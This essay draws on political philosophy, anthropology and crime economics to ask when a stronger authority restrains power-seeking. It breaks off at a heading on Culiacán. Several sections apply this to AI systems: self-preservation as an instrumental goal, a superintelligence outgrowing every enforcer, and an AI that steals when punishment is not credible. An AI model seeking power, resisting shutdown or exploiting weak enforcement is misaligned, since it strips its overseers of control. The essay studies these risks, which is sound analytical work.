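# Restraining power-seeking by a stronger authority, and what happens when the agent is stronger than the enforcer

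## Why agents seek power, and the remedy of a common authority

Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep the ability to get one's way, usually because that ability helps with some further goal. Examples include a politician courting donors, a firm buying up its rivals, and a state building an army. Most power-seeking is ordinary, but some is dangerous. Political thinkers have long proposed restraining the dangerous kind by setting an authority over everyone that is strong enough to punish anyone. Police forces, competition regulators and constitutional courts all apply some version of this standard remedy. Each is an enforcer, meaning a person, institution or machine that detects rule-breaking and stops or punishes it.

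Researchers who study AI risk also ask whether capable AI systems might seek power against the wishes of the people who built them, and whether the old remedy of a common authority would restrain such systems. The answer depends partly on how strong the systems become compared with whoever polices them, and partly on why agents seek power at all. There are two explanations for power-seeking, one based on the agent's surroundings and the other on its goals.

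### Life without a common authority

The explanation that agents seek power because of their surroundings goes back to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War and concluded that almost any government was better than another such war. In *Leviathan* (1651), he asked what life would be like with no government, a condition later writers call the state of nature.

Hobbes argues that people are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest. Everyone can therefore hope to get what they want, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. Someone who farms a good piece of land must expect others to join forces and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next group. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he names three causes of quarrel: competition, distrust (which he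 calls "diffidence") and glory.

Hobbes argues that people seek power mainly because they distrust one another. If anyone might attack, it is reasonable to strike first and to keep mastering others until nobody is left who could be a threat. A few people also enjoy conquest for its own sake and carry it further than safety requires. Because of them, those who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" cannot last long by only defending themselves, so they have to expand too.

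A rough calculation, which is not from Hobbes, shows how little suspicion it takes to make striking first worthwhile. Suppose a peaceable farmer would lose 100 if a neighbour attacked unopposed, but would lose only 5, in effort and risk, by striking first and removing the danger. Striking first is then better for the farmer if the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. The neighbour can make the same calculation about the farmer, and the farmer knows this, so the farmer has reason to put the chance higher still.

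Hobbes calls the result war. For him, war lasts as long as people know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if the fighting isn't constant. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

Hobbes thinks reason tells people to seek peace and to give up their claim to take whatever they like, but only if others do the same, because anyone who disarms alone is open to attack. Promises don't help, since neither side can be sure the other will keep them. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he writes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. His solution is for everyone to give their strength to one person or assembly, which can then frighten all of them into keeping the peace.

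The same chapter adds that people will fall back on their own strength if there is no common power, or if that power is "not great enough for our security". Hobbes sets no absolute figure for how great it must be, since that depends on the strength of the enemy people fear. The power is great enough when that enemy's chances of winning are not so plainly good that they tempt him to attack.

Scholars still disagree about what drives the conflict Hobbes describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out three readings. People may be short-sighted. They may be perfectly rational but caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Or the conflict may come from pride, envy and spite, in a few people or in everyone to some degree. Only the prisoner's dilemma reading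 attributes the conflict entirely to people's circumstances, and later theorists of international politics developed it more than the other two.

### States with nobody above them

Hobbes saw that his argument also applied to rulers. He wrote that kings face one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed, because no authority rules over them. He thought the consequences were milder than for individuals without a ruler, since a king who guards his frontier also protects his subjects' work.

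The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this the centre of a theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He contrasted the hierarchy within a country, where agents answer to an authority able to compel them, with the anarchy between countries, which have no authority above them. Anarchy in this sense doesn't mean disorder, and an anarchic system can stay quiet for decades. Waltz borrowed his method from economics. Economists can explain a market without looking inside each firm, and he thought one could explain the broad pattern of international politics without looking at each state's ideology or leaders. States have to look after themselves, so they watch one another's strength and try to balance it.

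John Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He starts from five assumptions:

- no authority stands above states;
- great powers always have some ability to attack;
- no state can be certain of another's intentions;
- survival comes first, because every other goal depends on it;
- states act rationally.

He infers from these premises that a state is safest when it is the strongest in the system. Great powers therefore try to dominate at least their own region, even if none of them began with aggressive aims. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) applies the argument to the past 226 years of great-power competition and to the next fifty. He writes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World's summary of the article).

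The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner and others have pointed out a weakness in this inference. Although being dominant may well be safe, trying to become dominant often isn't. Of the five bids for regional dominance that Mearsheimer discusses, four failed: Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. The exception is the United States, which had unusually weak neighbours. So anarchy may give every state a reason to want more power without making an attempt to seize it worth the risk.

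### Power as a means to almost anything

The other explanation applies even to an agent with no rivals. It is usually called instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses it in a 2025 essay. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in writing about AI, and David Thorstad, among other philosophers, disputes how much it proves. Money, allies and computing power help with curing a disease, winning an election or filling a warehouse with paper clips, so an agent with any such goal has some reason to collect them.

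Continuing to exist is useful in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it no longer exists, so even this errand gives it a reason to preserve itself.

They also describe an OpenAI experiment in which AI agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a space full of movable objects. The hiders earned reward only for evading the seekers, yet during training they learned to build shelters out of the objects. This is decent evidence that trained systems pick up useful means that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that power-seeking needs no rivals, because the hiders had opponents, so a Hobbesian could also cite the result.

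An agent's incentive to seek power also depends on its goal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the incentive to be stronger for ambitious goals that an AI pursues with little supervision, and slight for simple ones. Carlsmith adds that the agent needs enough time to acquire the power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time to do so.

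Hobbes gives two reasons why people seek power. In *Of the Difference of Manners* he attributes to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power", and explains it largely by insecurity, because people can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more. But he also describes happiness as a constant movement from one desire to the next, so people want to secure the means to whatever they will want later, a reason that would apply even to someone living alone.

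### Removing the motive or raising the price

The two explanations lead to different expectations of an authority. If rivalry is the cause and most agents want only to be safe, a strong enough authority removes their reason for seeking power. The farmer can put down his weapons because the sheriff now deters his neighbour, and he has no wish to pick them up again when the sheriff isn't watching.

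Suppose instead that agents seek power simply because it is useful. The authority doesn't make power less useful, but it penalizes agents for pursuing it. This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the expected penalty outweigh the expected gain. A deterred agent still wants power and will take it when the expected penalty falls far enough, whether because the enforcer has grown weak or because nobody is watching.

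Human societies seem to contain both kinds of case. Hobbes thought that people who love comfort submit readily to a common power, while the needy and the militarily ambitious want conflict to continue. He also noted that his readers locked their doors, and even the chests inside their houses, despite knowing that laws and armed officers existed to avenge any injury. Authority evidently doesn't remove the motive from everyone.

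Carlsmith's framework puts these considerations into one decision. It compares an agent's best "rogue" option (one that seeks power in ways that others did not intend and would not accept) with its best ordinary one. The example is an employee wondering whether to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice turns on that chance and on four attitudes:

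- **Satisfaction:** how much she likes her job and her life as they are.
- **Ambition:** how much she wants the $10 million, given life on the run.
- **Inhibition:** how much she minds the lying and stealing it would take.
- **Failure aversion:** how much she dreads a failed attempt, above all getting caught.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Let *p* be her chance of success, and write *S*, *A*, *I* and *F* for the four attitudes in the order above. Stealing is the rational choice for her when

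*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*.

Suppose *S* = 3, *A* = 10, *I* = 1, *F* = 2 and *p* = 0.5. The left side is then 3.5, which is more than *S*, so she steals. Any one of four changes would stop her. Better security that cuts her chance of success to 40 percent would lower the left side to 2.4, and a punishment she dreads twice as much would lower it to 2.5. A stronger conscience, with *I* at 3, would also lower it to 2.5, and a job she valued at 4 would raise *S* above the left side.

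Security and punishment are structural remedies, which change an agent's options and their consequences but not its goals. A better conscience is an agent-level remedy, which changes what the agent wants or is willing to do. Carlsmith calls roughly the same two approaches option control and motivation control, and points out that ordinary societies use both against crime, by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed and by teaching children that it is wrong.

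In Hobbes's state of nature, *S* is very low because people who live quietly get robbed or killed. An authority that ends this danger raises *S* for everyone, as well as lowering *p* and raising *F* for would-be attackers. But when an agent is already safe and wants power because it is useful, punishment can change only *p* and *F*.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues use both explanations for AI systems. Their structural version is close to Hobbes. They argue that even an agent that wants only to survive often has good reason to seek power if others may attack it and it can't rely on anyone to retaliate on its behalf. Its surroundings are enough to give it that reason, even if it has no *animus dominandi*, or lust for domination.

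This analogy fits some cases better than others. If several AI systems fear one another, an authority above them all could reduce that fear much as Hobbes described. The analogy is weaker for an AI system that fears its own overseers. Hobbes's subjects obey in return for protection, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he left them a right to resist a sovereign who threatens their lives. Overseers who can shut a system down or retrain it offer no such bargain, so a system that wants to preserve itself or its goals would have reason to fear the authority too.

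Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that an AI with unintended goals need not be a disaster as long as people keep enough power to prevent the harm it attempts. Much of the worry about people losing that power centres on superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and on the possibility that such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one agent dominate all the others. Carlsmith points out that the AI's decision whether to seek power becomes much simpler in that extreme case. Success is so likely (*p* approaches 1) that the AI hardly needs to weigh failure (*F* drops out). Its inhibitions also count for less (*I* shrinks), since with many routes to power it can probably find one it doesn't mind. The AI then only has to prefer having the power to its best alternative.

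Put together, these points make an argument in four steps:

1. A superior authority suppresses power-seeking among the agents under it.
2. It does so only while it is stronger than each of those agents.
3. AI systems may become stronger than every institution that could enforce rules on them.
4. Structural remedies would then fail, leaving only agent-level ones.

Steps 1 and 2 are Hobbes's, with his condition about a power "not great enough" made explicit. Step 3 is a forecast, and Carlsmith thinks it far from obvious that the first superintelligence would have a decisive lead, since it would emerge into a world already full of other capable AI systems. Step 4 doesn't quite follow, because even when *p* is 1, the AI still compares power with *S*, which depends partly on what others offer it for leaving power alone. Changing that offer is a structural remedy that doesn't require anyone to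 be strong enough to punish the AI.

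## How weaker parties create an authority stronger than any of them

An authority can restrain people only while it is stronger than each of them, yet the people who run it are individually no stronger than anyone else. A king may be old, ill or a poor fighter. The force he commands comes from the people he rules, and they have to keep supplying it.

### Equality and the covenant

Hobbes grants that some people are plainly stronger in body or quicker in mind than others, but he calls people equal because nobody is far enough ahead to be safe from a secret plot, or from weaker people who join forces because they face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, since prudence comes from experience and people who spend equal time on the same things gain about equal amounts of it. He adds, at least half in jest, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom,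 and he takes this as a sign that it is evenly divided.

This equality makes life without government dangerous, but it also makes government possible, because enough people acting together can overpower anyone.

Hobbes argues, though, that numbers alone aren't enough. When each member of a crowd follows his own opinion about how to use its strength, the members get in one another's way, and a handful of people who agree can subdue them all. An alliance for one battle doesn't solve the problem either, because the allies fall out once the enemy has gone. Bees and ants cooperate without a ruler, but Hobbes thinks people can't, partly because they compete for honour and partly because many of them believe they could run things better than whoever is in charge.

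The ruler Hobbes proposes, the sovereign, gets his strength from a covenant, or binding agreement, that each person makes with every other. Each gives up the right to govern himself on condition that the others do the same, and the sovereign may then use the strength of all of them against any one of them. A thief who could have taken on the king alone now faces the king's guards, the magistrates and the neighbours who will turn him in. As Hobbes sets it up, the sovereign promises the subjects nothing in return, so they can't accuse him of breaking the agreement. (He also insisted that sovereignty stay undivided, which defenders of constitutional checks reject.)

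Hobbes says that covenants without the sword are only words, so it isn't obvious why anyone would keep the covenant that creates the enforcer. He gives part of an answer in his reply to people who think it reasonable to break a promise whenever they benefit from it. In a state of war, nobody can hope to survive on his own strength or wit without allies. Someone who openly breaks agreements can join a group, or stay in one, only through the other members' mistakes, and it is foolish to rely on such mistakes for survival. Hobbes argues similarly that a rebel may end up on the throne but had no good reason to expect it, and that his success teaches others to try the same thing on him.

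Both replies rely on equality. They give a reason for restraint to someone who needs confederates and can't reasonably expect a rebellion to succeed, but not to an agent that could survive alone and has good grounds for expecting to win.

David Hume's *Of the Original Contract* gives a less tidy account that removes most of the puzzle, because no one in it ever has to trust a whole population of strangers at once. Hume agrees that people so nearly equal in bodily force could at first come under authority only by consent, but he doubts that they ever made a general agreement to submit. In his account, a chieftain who had probably gained his influence in a war dealt with each emergency as it arose, ruling more by persuasion than by command. People found this useful, so he intervened more often, and obedience became a habit. The group had a government in the full sense only once the chieftain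 could use force on those who refused to obey.

Hume also thought that almost every government on record had begun in conquest or usurpation. Hobbes allows for this too, since a conqueror can become sovereign by sparing his enemies' lives if they submit. But even a conqueror needs an army that obeys him.

### Authority and actual strength

A sovereign can therefore have every right to his subjects' help and still not get it. Sandra Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014) traces how Hobbes came to take this problem seriously. Field distinguishes the sovereign's authority (*potestas* in Latin), which is what he is entitled to, from his capacity (*potentia*), which is what he can actually bring about. English uses "power" for both.

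In his books of 1640 and 1642, Hobbes treated authority and capacity as practically the same. He reasoned that subjects had given up their right to resist, so the sovereign had their strength, and fear of punishment would keep disobedience rare. Field argues that by *Leviathan* he recognized that a sovereign's authority can stay the same while his capacity falls. Hers is a minority view, since most scholars read Hobbes's theory as about authority alone, but it fits well with his later worries about subjects who become too popular or too rich to punish.

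Field connects the shift to a change in what Hobbes meant by power. Hobbes had earlier equated a person's power with natural faculties such as strength and wit. In *Leviathan*, it is whatever means a person has to get what he wants, and the most useful of these is other people's help. If two people race for an apple, the faster one gets it as long as everybody respects the rules of the race. If they don't, the slower one may get it because he has friends who block the way or enough money to buy the apple.

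This also explains why soldiers, guards and executioners obey a sovereign who couldn't personally force any of them to. On Field's reading, each does his part because he believes the others will do theirs and would punish him if he refused. As long as that belief lasts, it gives the sovereign as much real power as superior force gives a conqueror. Hobbes wrote in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people".

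### Coalitions without a ruler

Many small societies have no strong rulers. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argues that the members keep these societies equal on purpose. They disapprove of bossiness, especially in leaders, and the followers dominate the leaders, which he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy. Researchers had mostly explained the lack of strong rulers by environment or social structure, but Boehm found egalitarian behaviour in too wide a range of settings for that to be convincing. Hobbes, by contrast, assumed that people needed a sovereign to combine their strength for long. As evidence he pointed to peoples in America who, he believed, had no government beyond small families and lived brutishly as a result.

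*Boehm*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, summarizes Boehm's view that nomadic foragers would dominate others if they could, but care more about not being dominated. They therefore join forces against anyone who starts to act like a despot, which is why they lack the despots found among apes and in most settled farming societies. Boehm (2001) later developed the idea at book length in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, drawing on his work with human and nonhuman primates.

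If Boehm is right, a coalition can restrain the strong without handing its strength to a sovereign whom its members would then have to fear. His account is an interpretation, and it reads intentions into customs that may have several causes. The arrangement also looks easier to run in a band of a few dozen, where everyone can see who turned up to help, than in a city. Boehm himself wrote, in a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, that any reverse dominance hierarchy contains a potentially explosive political tension.

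Bands and states share a condition that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "approximate equality". People differ in strength and even more in intellect, but no individual is so much more powerful than the rest that he could dominate them for long without help, since even the strongest has to sleep. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart lists this among the obvious facts about human beings that explain why every legal system contains certain basic rules.

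Hart thinks this fact also explains why punishment works. The advantages of mutual restraint are so plain that those who would cooperate willingly normally outnumber and outmatch any likely combination of lawbreakers. Without enough willing supporters, a government couldn't coerce anyone. But the supporters don't have to include everybody, so a coalition strong enough to stop any one person from taking over may still oppress the people it leaves out. Hart points to slave-owning societies, where a dominant group kept the protection of the rules for itself and used its combined force to hold down everyone else.

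### A contest in numbers

A simple formula, which comes from none of these authors, shows how much difference combining makes. Suppose one challenger fights a coalition of enforcers. Let *S* be the challenger's strength (not the satisfaction it stood for in the employee example) and *E* the coalition's total strength. The challenger wins with probability

*p* = *S*ᵐ / (*S*ᵐ + *E*ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive greater strength is. When *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win, and when *m* is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins. In an example with *m* = 2, there are nine enforcers, each of strength 1.

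A challenger of strength 4 beats any one of the nine 94 percent of the time. If it could fight them one after another without tiring, it would beat them all about 58 percent of the time. If they fight together, *E* is 9 and its chance drops to about 16 percent. If only half the coalition's strength joins the fight, the chance rises to 44 percent. A challenger of strength 20 wins 83 percent of the time even when all nine fight together.

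| Contest | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 4 against the full coalition (9) | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| Strength 4 against half the coalition (4.5) | 47% | 44% | 38% |
| Strength 20 against the full coalition (9) | 69% | 83% | 96% |

A higher *m* helps whichever side is stronger, so weapons or tactics that make strength more decisive help the coalition while it is stronger and hurt it once it is weaker. At every value of *m* above 0, the odds are even when *S* equals *E*, so the mechanism depends on no agent being stronger than all the others combined.

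The formula also supports Hobbes's remark that small alliances give no security, because a small addition to either side is enough to decide the outcome. Adding one person to a side raises its chance of winning from 50 to 64 percent when three people face three, but only to 50.2 percent when three hundred face three hundred.

However, deterrence can fail while the challenger is still the weaker side. Given the attitudes assumed for her, the employee who considered robbing her company would do it if her chance of success were above about 45 percent. A challenger with the same attitudes would attack the full coalition once its strength passed 8.2, slightly less than the coalition's. A desperate challenger that would accept a 10 percent chance of success would attack at a strength of just over 3. The coalition therefore needs to be stronger than a challenger by some margin, and that margin must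 be wider the more its members fear someone with little to lose.

The same arithmetic applies if the enforcers are AI systems. Dan Hendrycks has proposed an "AI Leviathan" in which AI systems would combine to restrain any one of them that sought power.

### When the coalition doesn't act together

The nine enforcers are stronger than the challenger only if they show up. Suppose each counts the effort and risk of showing up as a loss of 5, and loses 100 if the challenger wins. If eight others are already coming, the ninth person's presence cuts the challenger's chance of winning from 20 percent to about 16.5 percent. That is worth only 3.5 to the ninth person, who does better by staying home. The eighth then stays home too, because with seven others coming his help is worth only 4.6 to him. The seventh still comes, because his help is worth about 6. That leaves seven enforcers, and the challenger's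 chance rises to about 25 percent.

A fine of 2 for staying home would bring all nine back. Hart explains the purpose of sanctions in a similar way. He thinks most people obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment, but would be foolish to go on obeying if others could enjoy the benefits of the system without doing their share. Punishing the few who shirk protects the people who would have cooperated anyway. The coalition would again have to collect the fine.

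Mistaken or uncertain beliefs can do more damage than laziness. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising how easily the few govern the many, because the governed always have force on their side and rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

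Hume argues that fear can't be the foundation of a tyrant's rule, because a tyrant is physically no more frightening than anyone else. People fear him because they expect others to obey him. Similarly, a ruler's favours are worth seeking only if people already expect him to hold power. Hume thinks these expectations rest on the opinions that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property.

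A ruler whom everyone hates can survive for a long time on such expectations. In his essay on the original contract, Hume describes a man with a small faction who takes control of a people a hundred times more numerous. He keeps them from assembling or communicating openly, so his enemies never learn how many they are. Even his henchmen may all wish him gone, but none knows what the others intend. In the contest formula with *m* = 2, his faction would have about a one in ten thousand chance of winning if everyone else opposed it together, but an even chance if only one opponent in a hundred acted.

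The same uncertainty can bring down an enforcer whom most people support. As Field points out, a subject who suspects that others are about to withdraw their support has reason to withdraw his own first, to avoid ending up on the losing side. The enforcer can therefore fall even while its laws and barracks remain intact. A challenger can defeat the enforcer without matching its full strength if it convinces enough of the enforcer's supporters that the others won't defend it.

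### When one agent outgrows the rest

The coalition can also lose when all its members turn out. Among human beings, this usually happens because the challenger has built its own coalition. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares power to a falling body that picks up speed. Field explains that having many supporters is a sign of power, which attracts more supporters. When enforcers change sides, the challenger also gains the strength that the coalition loses. If two of the nine enforcers stay home, the challenger of strength 4 wins 25 percent of the time. If those two change sides, it wins 42 percent of the time, and with a third defector it is more likely to win than lose.

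A powerful subject can weaken the sovereign without planning a rebellion. He may only want to have his own way and escape punishment when he breaks the law. Hobbes saw that this leaves the sovereign with no good option. If the sovereign ignores the defiance, everyone sees that the subject can get away with it, and more people join him. If the sovereign buys him off, others learn that threats work. Field gives the example of Charles I, who tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, met resistance, and then found that concessions to the Scots and to Parliament only brought further demands. Hobbes's advice was to cut such people down before their influence grew. Field doubts that a sovereign can always do this, since an army commander, for example, has to be popular with his troops to do his job.

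Someone who becomes strong in this way still depends on his followers' opinion of him, as any ruler does, and they can desert him. Hart considers a more extreme case, in which some individuals are immensely stronger than the rest and need less sleep. They could gain much from aggression and little from mutual restraint. Lawbreakers might then be stronger than the law's supporters, and trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as leaving them alone. The weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and live under their "protection".

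Hart expected several such strongmen to emerge, each with his own following. They would sometimes fight, though the risk of losing might keep an uneasy peace among them. They might also accept rules about matters they didn't care to fight over. He thought international relations already looked like this. Because states had differed so much in strength, nobody could organize sanctions against the strongest, and international law had covered only questions that no powerful state considered vital.

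The terms the weaker parties can get depend on how much of a threat they still pose. The challenger of strength 20 loses to the nine enforcers about one time in six, so it has some reason to offer them a deal if fighting would bring it heavy losses. At a strength of 200, it would lose about one time in five hundred and would gain very little from a deal.

In the section "Of Justice" in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines creatures living among us who can reason but are so weak that they could never resist us or make us regret mistreating them. He thinks our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice in the strict sense. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them. If an AI system ever became as superior to people as people are to these imagined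 creatures, people would depend on its kindness.

Hume thought that animals were already in this position, and he gave examples of people treating one another the same way. Europeans imagined themselves that superior to the native peoples of America, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. But men could keep this up by force only while they were united, and Hume believed that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by winning some of them over. The weak can do this when the stronger side is a coalition. If it were a single agent that needed no allies, they could only try to win over the agent itself.

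## Policing: deterrence, arrest and the outgunned police force

A police force is the most familiar coalition with authority over individuals. Its officers prevent crime partly by deterrence and partly by incapacitation, which removes an offender's means of doing harm. Incapacitation works whatever the offender wants or fears, but someone has to catch and hold him.

### When breaking the rule pays

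Suppose an agent gains *G* by breaking a rule if it gets away with it, suffers a penalty *F* if it doesn't, and gets *B* from complying. Let *p* be the chance of being caught and punished. (In the employee example *p* was the chance of success, so the letter now runs the other way.) The agent breaks the rule if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* > *B*.

With *G* = 10, *F* = 20 and *B* = 1, deterrence requires *p* to be at least 0.3. A more skilful agent, who leaves less evidence or flees faster, lowers *p*, so the penalty has to rise steeply to compensate.

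| Chance of being caught and punished | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 170 |
| 0.01 | 890 |

Penalties are limited because a court can't take more from people than they have. If the penalty *F* can't exceed 50, no penalty deters the agent once the chance of being caught, *p*, is below 0.15. An agent that would lose any fight with the police can therefore still escape deterrence if it is good enough at hiding or running. Someone who already faces the maximum penalty also risks no further punishment by shooting the officer who comes to arrest him.

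The condition also gives a reason to prefer likely punishments to harsh ones. Durlauf and Nagin compare the two by holding the expected sentence constant, so that a higher chance of capture goes with a shorter term. If *pF* is likewise fixed at 6, a penalty of 60 imposed a tenth of the time leaves crime worth 3 to the offender, more than the 1 from complying. A penalty of 10 imposed six times in ten makes crime worth −2. The difference arises because an offender who is caught loses the gain as well as receiving the penalty. If caught thieves could keep what they stole, this advantage would disappear.

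### Whether the enforcer will follow through

So far the penalty has been automatic, but in practice someone has to decide to impose it, and doing so is expensive and sometimes deadly. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models this decision as a simple game. A superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either accept the harm or pay to take the zinc back and punish the thief, for example with a fine, a cap on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of its internet access.

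The AI does best by stealing unpunished, less well by trading, and worst by stealing and being punished. It moves first, so it has to work out what the humans will do once the zinc is gone. Suppose the theft does them 8 units of harm. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost 5, they will do it, and the AI, foreseeing this, trades. If it would cost 12, they are better off putting up with the loss, and the AI steals. The humans are able to punish it in both cases, but only in the cheaper one do they have a credible sanction, meaning a punishment that the enforcer can impose and would find worth imposing. (Thompson goes on to cases in which no sanction is possible.)

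He concludes that people may sensibly tolerate some offences by an AI, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. A thief could exploit this by repeatedly stealing small amounts. If punishment costs 5, the humans will let a theft of 4 go, and ten such thefts cost them 40. But this game is played only once. An enforcer who expects to meet the same thief again, or others who are watching, has a reason to punish at a loss now to reduce later thefts.

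The two calculations are connected because *p* is the product of the chances that the police identify the offender, are able to seize him, and go through with the arrest. If the first two chances are 90 percent each and the last is 30 percent, *p* is about 0.24, and the offender in the numerical example expects to gain from the crime. An offender who can't hide from the police or outfight them can still lower *p* by making them stand to lose too much from arresting him.

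### What police and sentences do to crime

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities hire officers when crime rises, so a simple comparison can make it look as though police cause crime. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky avoided this problem in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004) by studying police who were deployed for another reason. After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside every Jewish institution in the country. The locations of these buildings had nothing to do with car theft, so Di Tella and Schargrodsky could compare blocks with and without a guard. Car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 percent relative to the others. There was no appreciable change one or two blocks away.

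That is a large effect, but it covers a very small area and applies to officers standing still in plain sight. For whole forces, Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary (2018) used records from medium and large American cities between 1960 and 2010 and corrected for errors in the official counts of police. They estimated that 10 percent more officers reduced violent crime by about 3.4 percent and property crime by 1.7 percent. Their estimate for murder was a 6.7 percent reduction, though it is less precise. Estimates like these can't show how much of the reduction came from deterrence and how much came from locking up offenders.

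The conventional wisdom since the Enlightenment has been that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues more specifically that the certainty of being apprehended deters people, and that the severity of the punishment matters less. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his earlier work by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the chance of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Tyler (2024) also considers speed, ranking it behind likelihood and ahead of severity.

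Severe punishment does deter some crime. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared this group with similar offenders who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of only one. Felony arrests were 17 to 20 percent lower in the group facing the third strike, a modest reduction for a threat of that size.

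The evidence from places that suddenly lost their police is cruder and more dramatic. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police, and for the rest of the war the country had only an improvised watch corps. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred. The courts imposed far heavier sentences on the few robbers who came before them, but this didn't help. Fraud and embezzlement hardly rose. Andenaes explained that anyone who discovers a fraud usually knows who committed it, so offenders still expected to be found out.

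Occupied Denmark was abnormal, but something similar happened in peacetime Montreal. On 7 October 1969 the city's police walked out over pay for about sixteen hours. Robbers hit at least six banks and crowds looted around a hundred shops. Taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company whose airport monopoly they resented, and a provincial police corporal was shot dead there. The province brought in the army and ordered the strikers back to work.

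Most people in Montreal stole nothing that night, which fits H. L. A. Hart's view that most people obey the law for reasons other than fear. But a small number who were waiting for *p* to fall still wrecked part of the city centre.

### Preventing crime without frightening anyone

A natural experiment in Italy separates incapacitation from deterrence unusually well. In the summer of 2006, Italy's parliament released roughly a third of the country's prisoners because its prisons were overcrowded. It cancelled up to three years of each released prisoner's sentence, but anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the cancelled time on top of the new sentence.

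Two people convicted of the same crime could therefore be released on the same day but face different penalties for a new crime, depending only on when they had entered prison. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova (2009) found that each extra month a former prisoner faced for a new crime cut the chance of reoffending within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, so twelve extra months would cut it by about 2 points. This is better evidence that severity deters than Nagin's conclusion might suggest, perhaps because these people knew exactly how much extra time they faced.

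Crime still rose after the release. Paolo Buonanno and Steven Raphael (2013) used this increase to estimate the incapacitation effect of prison, which was sizeable and was larger in places that had previously locked up fewer people. Some of the released prisoners went back to crime even though they faced a heavier threat of punishment than most offenders, so prison had been restraining people whom the threat did not deter.

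Incapacitation is an attractive remedy for agents that threats can't deter, and it would matter for AI systems if they were indifferent to penalties. But it demands more of the enforcer than deterrence, which only requires that the government's threats be believed. To incapacitate an agent, the government has to overpower it and keep it restrained for the whole sentence. It also usually has to wait until the agent has done something that reveals the danger it poses.

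### Why one officer can be weaker than the suspect

An officer making an arrest is often smaller than the suspect and sometimes worse armed. By the contest formula, with *m* = 2, a suspect twice as strong as the officer would win the fight 80 percent of the time. But the officer can radio for help, and if ten officers come looking for him afterwards, his chance of beating them together is under 4 percent. His chance of winning both fights is about 3 percent. Most suspects can roughly estimate these odds, so they rarely fight the arresting officer.

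The lone officer relies on the strength of people who aren't there. This works only if those people exist, will come, and can arrive before the suspect has got what he wants.

Deterrence also depends on not too many people offending at once. Suppose a police force can arrest 30 looters in a night, and people will loot if the chance of arrest is below 0.3. If each person expects 50 others to be out looting, the chance is about 0.6 and everyone stays home. If each expects 200, the chance is about 0.15, so they loot and the expectation comes true. The same number of police can therefore prevent looting or fail to, depending on what people expect, a point Mark Kleiman developed in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). An organised group has a great advantage because it can decide when everyone comes out.

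### Culiacán, October 2019

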